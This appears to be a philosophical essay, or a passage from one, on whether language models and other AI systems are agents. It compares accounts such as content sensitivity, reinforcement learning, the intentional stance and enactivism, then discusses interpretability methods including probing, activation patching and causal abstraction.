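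Someone could insist that AlexNet is a very simple agent whose only action is labelling pictures. Joyce Chai and Peter Railton of the University of Michigan allow for such simple cases in *Agency in Humans and AI* by treating agency as a profile of capacities that a system can have to different degrees. They list seven: representing the world and one's options, having goals, assigning expected values to the options, choosing between them, planning, learning when results differ from expectations, and doing all this without much outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, has them to a low degree, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room.

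Using profiles avoids an unhelpful argument about where agency begins, but it does not make responding to content sufficient for agency. Responding to content is at most part of the first capacity, and a system could do it very well without having any goals.

### What else an agent might need

Potter and Mitchell chose their eight conditions to block explanations of behaviour that leave the agent out. Someone might say that an organism's surroundings determine what it does, that one of its parts does, or that the physics of its smallest components does. The conditions are:

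1. *Thermodynamic autonomy*: a physical boundary, such as a cell membrane, separates the system from its surroundings and helps it stay out of equilibrium with them.
2. *Persistence*: the system lasts long enough to have effects. A rock lasts because it is hard, but an organism lasts by constantly rebuilding itself.
3. *Endogenous activity*: some of the system's behaviour starts from within, and outside signals adjust it.
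4. *Holistic integration*: the parts influence one another so much that no single part determines what the system does.
5. *Low-level indeterminacy*: the exact physical state of the system does not fix its next state.
6. *Multiple realisability*: many different physical states can realise the patterns that affect behaviour.
7. *Historicity*: past selection or learning explains why the system responds to those patterns as it does.
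8. *Agent-level normativity*: things can go well or badly for the system as a whole.

The last condition best explains why content sensitivity is not enough. A brain's visual system may respond to what its states represent, but natural selection acted on whole animals, not visual systems. Most cells in an animal's body cannot reproduce directly, so their work has value only through what it does for the animal. On this account, seeing a predator means danger for the animal but has no meaning for its visual cortex. The fifth condition does not help to separate agents from anything else, since even a stone meets it.

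*Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (Shea, 2025) adds a different requirement, that a system have some unity of purpose. Many philosophers think that internal states really have contents, which each state gets from its own relations and history. On this view, the contents of different states can still push a system in opposite directions. For example, a house might have a heater that comes on below 22 degrees and a separate air conditioner that comes on above 20. At 21 degrees, both run. Each controller responds correctly to the temperature, but the two work against each other and waste electricity.

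Shea thinks that agents need ways of preventing this kind of conflict. *Representation and Agency* gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also wants to keep the respect of friends. To achieve either aim, this person has to weigh the two fairly consistently instead of switching between them from moment to moment. People often fail at this, so Shea does not demand perfect consistency. Better ways of maintaining unity of purpose make a system more of an agent, and the need for them grows as the system gets better at pursuing complicated goals. This seems right, but unity of purpose can hardly be enough for agency either, since even a thermostat has no conflicting goals, having at most one.

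### Learning from consequences

Butlin argues that AlexNet is not an agent because it is not sensitive to the effects of its outputs. AlexNet learned by *supervised learning*, in which the training procedure compares each output with the correct one. Labelling one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In *reinforcement learning*, a system receives rewards instead of correct answers, and each output affects the situation it faces next. To do well, it has to learn which outputs lead to situations where it can get more reward. Butlin calls an output *instrumental* if the system produces it because it leads to such situations, and holds that systems that learn to produce instrumental outputs are agents.

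His main example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games at a human level from the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN uses a method called Q-learning. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the system's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the method moves this estimate in the direction of an error:

error = *R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

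Here *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the action with the highest estimate in *s*′, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the warehouse robot learns in this way. With a low battery, it can deliver one more parcel for a reward of 1 and then run flat, or return to its dock for no reward. Once recharged, it can deliver several parcels for a reward of 5. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update moves the estimate halfway towards its target. The first time the robot docks, the error is 0, because docking gives no reward and the estimate for delivering with a full battery is still 0. After the robot makes those deliveries, that estimate rises to 2.5. The next time it docks, the error is 0.9 × 2.5, or 2.25, so the estimate for docking rises to about 1.13. The estimate for delivering one more parcel on a low battery can never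 rise above 1, so the robot will come to prefer the dock, even though docking itself gives no reward.

The robot in the earlier examples, which learned from labelled records of past trips, might go home at the same charge as the robot that learned from rewards, and its *h* might have the same content. But on Butlin's account only the robot that learned from rewards is an agent, since only it learned to go home because of what going home leads to. His account therefore adds a real condition to content sensitivity, but it also makes agency depend on how a system learned, so two robots with the same weights could differ in whether they are agents. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) also distinguishes this minimal agency from a more demanding form in systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead.

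Learning from rewards does not require a system to recognise that it was wrong about anything, an ability that Bielecka and Miłkowski consider important in *Representationalism and Rationality*. They describe a student, Alice, who waits for the 9:05 bus to her university, unaware that the company cancelled the service the day before. Waiting will not get her there, but she is not being irrational. The natural explanation is that she represents the situation falsely. They conclude that rational agents who make mistakes must have representations. They add that learning from mistakes requires at least simple representations, because agents become more successful as their representations become more accurate.

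Alice's false belief, which she can correct, explains both why she is waiting at that stop and why she would leave at once if a stranger told her about the cancellation. A critic might reply that she merely has a habit of waiting there, but a habit would explain only the waiting.

Bielecka and Miłkowski also distinguish two ways of correcting errors. A system can adjust itself through simple feedback, as a thermostat does, without being sensitive to what its states represent. A more complex system can check a representation's accuracy against several sources of information. For example, a robot that compared its battery sensor with a record of how far it had driven could discover that one of them was wrong. Content plays a larger role here than in the thermostat, but Bielecka and Miłkowski do not claim that every agent can check its representations this way. They define an agent as anything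 that can pursue goals, and accept that a bacterium may follow a chemical without representing anything.

### The intentional stance

If a bacterium is an agent but represents nothing, content sensitivity is not necessary for agency. Dennett's view gives a different reason to doubt that it is necessary. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. With the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and the system's exact make-up. With the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed. With the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do what would satisfy those wants.

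All three can apply to the warehouse robot. An engineer could predict its behaviour by calculating the voltages in its chip or by using the rule that it docks when *h* exceeds 0.5. A visitor who knows nothing about *h* could predict the same behaviour by supposing that the robot wants to avoid running flat and believes its battery is low. On Dennett's view, if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, there is no further fact about whether the system really has beliefs and desires.

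*Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains why Dennett does not regard this as a matter of opinion. He imagines Martians so intelligent that they can predict everything we do from physics alone. If they never attributed beliefs to us, their predictions would still be right, but they would miss a real pattern in our behaviour. The pattern exists whether or not anyone uses it, but only someone who adopts the intentional stance will see it.

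Dennett also gives a reason for treating a thermostat differently from a person without supposing that the person has an extra ingredient. We can easily change what a thermostat's states are about by moving it from a room to a water tank. If we gave it several ways of measuring temperature and more ways of responding, this would be harder to do without rebuilding it. With enough such connections, a system would respond to a change in its surroundings by changing its own state. In Dennett's view, there is "no magic moment" at which real representation begins.

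To apply the criterion, we first identify internal states with content and then check whether they affect behaviour. Dennett reverses this order of explanation. He starts with behaviour that the intentional stance predicts, and only then interprets some internal states as representations because of what they contribute to that behaviour. A system could therefore be an agent without doing anything *because* of what its states mean.

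When we measure agency from behaviour, the result depends heavily on how the observer chooses to describe the system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a measure that counts a system as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is trying to achieve that goal as well as possible. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores highly, and one that wanders at random scores zero. But if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, we cannot tell from its movements whether it was trying to reach the black hole. Nor can we tell from a few successful runs through a maze whether the mouse wanted that piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply food. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure captures how well a model fits a system, not whether the system objectively has a goal. Dennett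 could accept much of this, since he does not think there is always one correct list of a system's desires.

### The lookup table

Ned Block raised a more fundamental objection in 1981. Suppose programmers write down a sensible reply to everything a visitor might say in an hour, taking account of everything said before. A machine stores all these conversations, and whenever the visitor types something, it finds one that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine's half of the conversation might be as good as a person's, and we could predict it just as well by taking the intentional stance. But the machine only looks up replies, so any intelligence the conversation shows belongs to the programmers.

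Defenders of behavioural tests usually reply that nobody could build such a machine. If the visitor can choose from 10,000 sentences at each turn, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of twenty remarks, roughly the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that holds such a conversation must therefore be doing something other than looking up replies. They conclude that good behaviour is strong evidence, though not proof, of a suitable inner organisation.

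Anyone who gives this reply concedes a lot, however, because it makes behaviour a *sign* of agency rather than what agency consists in. Chess programs can use smaller lookup tables, which list the outcome of every position with seven or fewer pieces on the board. A program that uses such a table will win every one of these endings that it can win, and a spectator who assumes that it wants to win will predict the result correctly. Dennett could say that the table is a very limited intentional system, like the thermostat. This is consistent, but it implies that what happens inside a system never decides whether it is an agent. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to keep some condition about internal states, though not necessarily content sensitivity.

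The objection does not apply directly to language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of only ten tokens, far more than GPT-3 has parameters. A model of that size cannot have stored a reply to every possible prompt, so it must produce most of its answers in some other way. It could still be responding only to form.

### Bodies that maintain themselves

*Enactive* theories hold that minds and agency arise from the activity by which living things keep themselves going. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) uses an enactive definition of agency with three conditions. The first, *individuality*, requires that a system produce or at least sustain itself and so separate itself from its surroundings. The second, *normativity*, requires that what is good or bad for the system follow from what it needs to continue. The third, *interactional asymmetry*,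 requires that the system itself regulate its exchanges with its surroundings according to those norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. It makes its own parts and the membrane around them through its metabolism. This makes sugar good for it and poison bad, and it moves to get more sugar. We can explain all this without mentioning a state that represents sugar. By contrast, when a nurse washes a hospital patient, the washing is good by the patient's norms, but the nurse is the one doing it.

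This seems to refute the necessity claim, but Potter and Mitchell would say the same bacterium responds to meaning, because its history made the chemical good for it. The disagreement is partly about what counts as content. If content must be capable of being false, the bacterium's response to sugar may not involve content, in which case there can be agency without content sensitivity. If a useful connection with the surroundings is enough, the bacterium does respond to content, but so might many other simple control systems.

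One can also doubt that agency requires self-maintenance. A woman who cannot breathe without a ventilator still acts when she writes a note to her doctor. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain this because they do not limit individuality to metabolism. On their view, a person is also a network of habits, which she maintains by exercising them, and the goals that come from this network are her own. But this makes it harder to rule out machines as agents in principle. A robot might maintain itself in a similar sense if its skills decayed without practice and it practised the ones its other habits depended on.

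### A language model on its own and in a loop

A *bare* language model only extends the text it receives, one token at a time. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) uses the term *language agent* for a language model inside a larger system that adds functions such as memory, planning and action selection.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how such a system usually works. Suppose a user asks it to buy a cinema ticket for Friday evening. A surrounding program writes a prompt that contains the request, a list of available tools and notes from earlier conversations. The model replies with some reasoning and a command, such as a search for film times. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the next prompt. This cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it. The paper calls the division between the model and the program "Cartesian", after Descartes' division between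 mind and body. The program controls which tools are available, what goes into memory and when the cycle stops. In a brain, the processes that predict, remember and choose actions are much more closely connected.

If responding to content were sufficient for agency, the bare model would already be an agent, because the same network responds to content with or without the loop. Barandiaran and Almendros note that older theories in the philosophy of mind lead to much the same result. If having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world, a model that advises someone to take an umbrella because it will rain meets that condition, even though it cannot pick up the umbrella.

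Under the intentional stance, the looped system is more of an agent than the bare model, but the difference is one of degree. A bare model will continue a detective's speech in one conversation and a thief's in the next, so an observer has to attribute new goals to it each time. The looped system has a lasting goal and a memory, so the observer can predict a longer run of its behaviour from fewer assumptions. For example, it will probably try another cinema if the first has sold out.

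*Agency in Humans and AI* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing capacities. Early versions of ChatGPT only reacted to prompts. A system that checks film times and reviews, considers what the user likes and then buys a ticket has more of the capacities of an agent, because it starts actions of its own and makes plans. But people still set most of such a system's goals, and it mainly chooses how to reach them. Chai and Railton point out that natural agents also revise their final goals. A user who asks for a ticket would probably not want the system to do that.

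Butlin's condition divides the cases differently. When a language model first learns to predict text, the next word in the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so the model's outputs do not affect its later inputs. A model with no other training fails the condition, even if someone later puts it in a loop. Course slides from Sorbonne Université attribute to Butlin the worry that language agents choose outputs by sampling from a statistical model of human language, which does not look like pursuing a goal. But many models now also undergo reinforcement learning. If a developer rewards a model only when it reaches the correct answer to a mathematical problem, training can strengthen the early steps of a solution because they lead to success later. A model with this training could therefore meet Butlin's condition even without a loop.

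Unity of purpose depends more on the loop, because the goal and the memory can stop the system from undoing its own work, though they do not guarantee it. The position paper *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* argues that these systems remain "ontologically stateless" despite their external memory and tools. In the usual design, the network has information from earlier steps only if the surrounding program supplies it again as text. Such a system can still have unity of purpose, since a person with severe amnesia can pursue a plan using a notebook. But if the program leaves the original goal out of a summary, the network cannot recover it from its weights.

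Tools also make it easier to learn from mistakes. A model that writes a program, runs it and sees an error message can revise the program. Barandiaran and Almendros claim that language models never notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them to look. Their claim fits early chatbots better than newer models trained to check their own reasoning. A correction usually lasts only as long as the text or memory that records it, because the model's weights stay the same.

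Neither system is an agent under the enactive conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that people maintain the model and its hardware, that its standards come from a loss function outside its own operation, and that it responds to prompts. They grant that the loop brings the system closer to meeting the third condition, because the system's outputs shape what it does next, but the loop does not help it meet the other two.

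Applying Potter and Mitchell's conditions gives a similar result. A trained network has a history, and many physical states can realise its patterns. The loop adds some activity that does not come directly from the user. But stored weights persist passively, as a rock does, rather than by maintaining themselves as an organism does, and the surrounding program is deliberately separate from the model. Training changed the network according to the outputs of the whole, much as selection acts on whole animals, but a low loss was not good *for* the network in the way that food is good for a bacterium.

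| Condition | Bare language model | The same model in a loop | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content sensitivity is enough | Agent, if its states have content that affects its outputs | Agent, on the same terms | The network's internal states |
| Predictable from beliefs and desires | To a small degree | To a greater degree | A lasting goal and memory |
| A profile of seven capacities | Low | Higher | Starting actions and planning |
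| Learned to use the effects of its outputs | Only after suitable reinforcement learning | Only after suitable reinforcement learning | The kind of training |
| Unity of purpose | Little across conversations | More, if the memory is reliable | Ways of keeping goals consistent |
| Learns from mistakes | Within one answer | Across a task | Feedback from tools |
| Potter and Mitchell's eight conditions | Not an agent | Not an agent, but closer | Self-maintenance and something at stake |
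| Enactive conditions | Not an agent | Not an agent, but closer | Self-production and norms of its own |

Mitchell (2023) also discusses AI directly in an excerpt from *Free Agents*, arguing that a system cannot learn about causes through passive observation. When one event regularly comes before another, the way to find out whether it causes the other is to prevent it and see what happens. A system that only receives data cannot do this, so Mitchell suggests that artificial general intelligence "may have to be earned through the exercise of agency". This might require a robot's body, but Mitchell also mentions software that acts in a simulated environment.

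Mitchell underestimates what a system can learn from other people's interventions. As *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out, the text that models learn from records the results of human efforts to control things. Without running a trial, a model can learn from a medical paper that a drug lowers blood pressure. But Mitchell's argument is stronger when a system has to act in a situation that nobody has described. A system that learns by trying things and observing the results handles such situations much better than a text predictor does. It could still fail Potter and Mitchell's conditions, because they require more than acting on the world.

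A company could give a looped model a bank account and make it pay for its own computing. The model would earn money by writing software, and the company would delete it if the money ran out. Its actions would then affect whether it continued to exist, so it would have something at stake, and its information about customers and prices would matter to its survival. But it would not make its own chips or repair its own memory, and the threat would come from a contract that the company could change. Potter and Mitchell could count this as a step towards agency, since their conditions come in degrees. An enactivist could reply that paying for computing is not the same as maintaining a body, but would then need to explain why buying replacement parts is so different from growing them.

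## What interventions on a network's internal states can show

If agency requires responding to content, whether a language model is an agent depends partly on what happens inside it. Researchers have far better access to a trained network than to any brain. They can record every activation, change any of them, and rerun the same input as often as they like. These experiments can show which internal states affect a network's behaviour, but it is harder to say whether they can show that the behaviour depends on what those states mean.

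### Reading a board from a list of moves

An influential early experiment used Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to give legal moves a high probability. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that Othello has far too many possible positions for the model to have memorised them all.

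Li's team used *probes* to look for a representation of the board inside the model. A probe is a separate classifier, usually a small one, that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. Researchers train it on examples with known answers and then test it on new ones. These probes predicted whether each square was black, white or blank, and they were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

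A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about a property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, connects this with mutual information, the measure that Kolchinsky and Wolpert also use. If *Z* is the property and *A* the activations, one can write it as

*I*(*Z*; *A*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *A*)

Here *H*(*Z*) is our uncertainty about the property before we know the activations, and *H*(*Z* | *A*) is our uncertainty after we know them. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than *H*(*Z* | *A*), so subtracting the loss from *H*(*Z*) gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the property. Suppose a robot's battery is low on half of its trips, which makes *H*(*Z*) 1 bit. If a probe's average loss is 0.15 bits, the activations carry at least 0.85 bits about whether the battery is low.

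But the list of moves also carries complete information about the board, since anyone who knows the rules can work out the position from it. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore consider the possibility that Othello-GPT stores only the moves, and that the probe learned the rules during its own training and computes the board from them. To make this less likely, researchers often restrict probes to simple calculations, such as a weighted sum of the activations.

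Even a very simple probe can give an engineer information that the network does not use. Suppose the warehouse robot's network has a second unit, *k*, with the activation σ(5 − 10*c*), and that the connection from *k* to the rest of the network has a weight of 0. At a charge of 30 per cent, *k* is 0.88, so a probe that checks whether *k* is above 0.88 will detect a low battery every time. Yet the engineer could set *k* to any value without changing the robot's behaviour.

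### Changing the activations

To find out whether a network uses a state, researchers change the state and observe the output. In *ablation*, they remove the information that the state carries. In *steering*, they add a multiple of a chosen vector to the activations:

*a* → *a* + α*v*

For example, *v* might be a model's average activation for plural words minus its average for singular ones. Subtracting *v* while the model processes "these" in "I ate these" should make "apple" more likely as the next word and "apples" less likely.

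In *activation patching*, researchers copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. The engineer who lowered *h* to its value at a higher charge was in effect patching an activation.

Li's team also edited the activations of Othello-GPT. Goldstein and Levinstein explain the idea with a simplified case in which one number in the activations is 1 when a square is black, 0 when it is blank and −1 when it is white. If changing the number from 1 to −1 makes the model predict moves that would be legal with a white disc on that square, the model was using the number to keep track of the square. The team's actual edits had this kind of effect, even when no legal game could reach the edited board. This is hard to explain if the model was only recalling games from its training data.

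Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the model's representations of the board are *causally effective*, meaning that its outputs depend on them. The experiment supports the claim of dependence, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the states are about a board. The position of the discs follows from the moves, so in every list of moves the model received, "the disc on F5 is black" was true exactly when the list had a certain complicated property. The edits cannot show whether the state represents the disc or that property of the list. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves observe that the rules of Othello are like a grammar, which makes some moves acceptable and others not.

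Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, also found that features could be decoded from networks that failed tests of whether they used those features. The experiment used 18 classes of pictures, each defined by a layout, a shape and a kind of edge. Simple classifiers could read these features from the networks' activations, and removing one feature left the others readable. But removing a feature did not change the networks' labels in the way the causal tests required. The method removed only the most prominent trace of a feature, so the networks may have relied on other traces. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the decoding and causal results might match if the tools were better.

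### Swapping states in an equality task

One successful edit shows that a state matters, but not how the network gets from its input to its answer. To study this, researchers compare many edits with the predictions of a simple model. The model is a *causal abstraction* of the network if interventions on the two match. Let *L* be the network, *H* the simple model and *i* an intervention on the network. Let τ translate the network's states into states of the model, and let ω translate interventions in the same way. The condition is then

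τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i))

If we change the network, run it and translate the result, it should match what we get by making the corresponding change in the simple model and running that. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the general theory, notes that researchers have applied such abstractions to weather patterns and human brains as well as to neural networks.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the method with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does. For example, the answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one. It is no for two diamonds and a smiling face with a frowning one.

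A simple model of the task has three steps. *B*₁ is 1 if the objects in the first pair match and 0 if they don't. *B*₂ does the same for the second pair. The answer is yes if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal. Suppose we suspect that certain units in a network do the work of *B*₁. We run the network on a *base* input, here two diamonds with a smiling and a frowning face, and then on a *source* input, a diamond and a square with two smiling faces. Next we run the base input again, but replace the activations of the suspected units with those from the source run. The simple model predicts what should happen:

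| Run | First pair | Second pair | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Matched | Mismatched | No |
| Source | Mismatched | Matched | No |
| Base, with the source's *B*₁ | Mismatched | Mismatched | Yes |

The prediction is informative because the network answered no in both earlier runs. If it now answers yes, it cannot simply be repeating one of those answers.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network with hand-chosen weights that works this way. The numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂ stand for the objects in the first pair. One unit computes max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and another computes max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Their activations are equal only when the objects match, so together the two units encode the value of *B*₁.

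Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of units. In a network that had learned the equality task, researchers could not find separate groups of units for *B*₁ and *B*₂. They found both variables after *rotating* the activations, which means describing them with new variables that combine several units. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 1 on the base input and 1 and 5 on the source input, and the later layers respond to their sum. We can describe the base state by its sum, 4, and its difference, 2. If we replace the sum with the source's, 6, and keep the difference, the activations become 4 and 2, which neither input produced. A search procedure can learn which rotation makes the results of the swaps match the simple model's predictions.

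*Interchange accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the network's answer agrees with the simple model's prediction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) measure it on swaps that the search procedure has not used. When matched and mismatched pairs are equally common, the accuracy should be compared with a baseline of about 50 per cent. Swapping *B*₁ then changes the predicted answer only half the time, so swapping a state that has no effect on the network's answer would still match the prediction in the other half.

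### Information, use and error

Interchange accuracy measures whether a state has the right effects. Harding asks what else it would take for the state to represent something, and draws three conditions from philosophers' accounts of representation:

1. *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
2. *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: the activations can be wrong about the property.

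To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding requires an ablation that makes every plausible probe for that property less certain, while leaving probes for other properties almost unchanged. The output should then get worse in the way expected from losing that information. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent probability and "are" at 1 per cent. If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50 per cent each, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the output may be worse, but the model still distinguishes singular from plural.

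An intervention must leave other properties alone because the same internal state can carry information about several of them. An experimenter who tries to remove information about grammatical number might also scramble the model's information about which noun goes with the verb. The model would then make mistakes with verbs, and she could wrongly conclude that it had been using the information about number.

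The third condition is included because information alone cannot explain error, as with the robot's sensor swap. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of someone wearing prism glasses. At first she reaches left for an object that is on her right, although her brain states carry as much information about its position as they would without the glasses.

Harding's test for error is to correct the state and see whether the output improves. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, might classify the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activations misrepresent the noun "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing those activations so that probes classify the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. The same test works on the warehouse robot after the sensor swap. With soft tyres and a full battery, *h*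 is 0.62 and the robot heads for the charger. If the engineer sets *h* to about 0.001, its normal value for a full battery, the robot goes back to delivering parcels.

The result counts as an improvement only because we assume the robot's task is to deliver parcels. Harding deliberately leaves the choice of task to the researcher. Suppose again that everyone who writes about Australia believes its capital is Sydney. An edit that makes a model say "Canberra" corrects an error if the task is to state facts, but introduces one if the task is to predict text. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, argues that a state should be able to misrepresent by the system's own standards, and that by those standards a model that predicts the next token well has made no mistake.

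*Representation in large language models* (2025) goes further and drops the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves. It also objects to making representation relative to a task. But without the possibility of error, it is hard to distinguish a state about the battery from one about whatever the sensor measures.

Geiger and colleagues apply all three conditions to the equality task. The state for *B*₂ carries information about whether the faces match, and the network uses it. To illustrate error, they imagine a network that treats one mismatched pair as matched and so answers wrongly. The network seems to misrepresent this pair, but a slightly different simple model, whose *B*₂ is also 1 for that pair, would fit the network perfectly. Under that model, the network's state means "matched, or this particular pair" and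 is correct. Interventions alone therefore do not establish that the state is in error. As Geiger and colleagues acknowledge, calling it an error requires a reason to prefer the model that fits less well, perhaps because it is simpler or because the larger system tends to correct such answers.

### Pathways the network does not use

A swap can also have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Sutter and colleagues mention a debate about such "interpretability illusions", and a variation on the robot example shows how one can arise. Suppose a unit *k* is 1 when the battery is low and −1 otherwise, but has no outgoing connections. Another unit, *d*, is 0 on every ordinary trip, but any positive value of *d* would send the robot home. Neither unit affects the robot's normal decisions.

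The engineer now patches the sum of *k* and *d* without changing the difference *k* − *d*. In the base run the battery is fine, so *k* is −1 and *d* is 0. In the source run the battery is low, so *k* is 1 and *d* is 0. Changing the sum from −1 to 1 while the difference stays at −1 gives a *k* of 0 and a *d* of 1, and the robot goes home. The patch has taken information from *k*, which the robot ignores, and sent it through *d*, a pathway the robot otherwise never uses. The result could wrongly suggest that the engineer has found the state the robot uses to detect a low battery.

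She could discover this by patching the units separately. Copying *k* or *d* alone would do nothing, because *k* has no connections and *d* is 0 in both runs. A network with thousands of units in each layer has many more combinations to check.

### When any algorithm fits

Rotations are a restricted kind of mapping, since each new variable is a weighted sum of activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. Sutter and colleagues proved that without it, under fairly weak assumptions, *every* algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of *every* network that performs the task.

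The proof's most important assumptions are that each input produces a different state in every layer, and that every layer has, for each possible output, a state that produces it. The first means that a layer's state identifies the input, so a complicated enough mapping can use that state to work out any value the algorithm would compute. The second means that, after a swap, the mapping can translate the altered values into a state that produces whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs form a countable set, that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and that the network already performs the task.

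Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a computer can learn such mappings in practice. On the equality task, flexible mappings reached an interchange accuracy of over 80 per cent with a network whose weights were still random. They also studied language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The models had to name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm finds the order of the names and then picks one. The two smallest models never learned the task, but flexible mappings still matched them to the algorithm. With random weights, the match was perfect for models of every size.

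A perfect score on a network that has learned nothing cannot be evidence that the network has a state for the order of the names. The results also suggest using simpler mappings, such as rotations, because a high score then depends more on what the network has learned. For the largest model, rotations came close to a perfect score only after full training, when the model could do the task.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and defend the definition. In their view, a network does implement every algorithm that some mapping fits, because the mapping gives real control over the network's outputs, but most of these algorithms explain very little. A good explanation should predict what the network does with new inputs. A child who solves the equality task with faces by comparing the pairs, as the simple model does, should also be able to solve it with up and down arrows. They cite work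 in which rotations that located meaningful variables helped predict a model's behaviour on variations of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

They also stress that the unnatural mappings were hard to learn. That is true of one algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first object and computes the answer from it. Its interchange accuracy stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of mapping. In the language models, however, flexible mappings succeeded completely.

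The theorem also weakens the reply to Lerchner that a mapping must preserve causal relationships. For a large network, this requirement excludes very little unless we also limit how complicated the mapping can be. That limit needs its own justification, and the ability to predict new behaviour seems the most promising.

### Every swap changes a vehicle

Suppose a researcher avoids both problems by using a simple mapping and checking each pathway, and she finds an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent. She still has not varied content independently of form, because she copied activations from one run to another, and replacing a state that means "matched" also replaces its form. This is the same difficulty as with the red and yellow bricks.

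Geiger and colleagues assume that the network's inputs represent shapes and faces, and then ask what its intermediate states represent. But as with the two warehouse robots, the same numbers could have stood for something else, such as arrows, and every swap would have had the same result.

If we have independent reasons to think that the inputs are about faces, perhaps from the network's training history, swaps can still show which internal states carry that content forward and how they affect the answer. Swaps can also refute a claim that a state's content explains an output, since a state that makes no difference to an output cannot be the reason for it.

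*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a state represents something only if later operations respond to what the state is about and not merely to its position among other states. A swap could not show this directly, because editing activations can change what a state is about only by changing its position.

### One state for many forms

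Less direct evidence could still favour the view that a network responds to meaning. Researchers could look for internal states that stay the same when the form of the input changes but its meaning does not. For example, Italian "burro" means "butter", but it is spelled the same as the Spanish word for "donkey". If a network treats words according to their form, the Italian and Spanish words should produce similar states. If it treats them according to meaning, the Italian word should produce a state like the one for "butter", and the Spanish word a state like the one for "donkey". Researchers could then patch the state for "burro" from an Italian sentence into an English one and see whether the model continues as if the sentence were about butter or about a donkey.

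A positive result would show that the network sorts words in a way that follows their meaning even when their spellings differ. This would exclude the simplest alternative, that the network responds only to the surface form of its input. It would not show that the later layers respond to anything except the form of the shared state. The network might have learned to group "burro" with "butter" because both words appear near words for bread, which is a fact about text.

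Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report some evidence of this kind. They studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from the company Anthropic, and looked for internal states that the model could put into words. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how a small change to the activations in a given layer would alter the model's final layer, both immediately and later in the text. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts:

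*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′)/∂*h*(*t*), for all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards

Here *h*(*t*) is the model's state at position *t* in the layer under study. From *J* they obtained one vector for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the state along a token's vector makes the model, on average, more likely to produce that token. The averaging is meant to identify tokens the model could produce if the occasion arose, not only those it is about to produce.

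The lens often produced words that were in neither the input nor the output. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top-ranked word in several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in earlier layers than "seven". The lens also produced words for things the model had recognised, including a picture of a face, a bug in a program and the function of a protein from its raw sequence.

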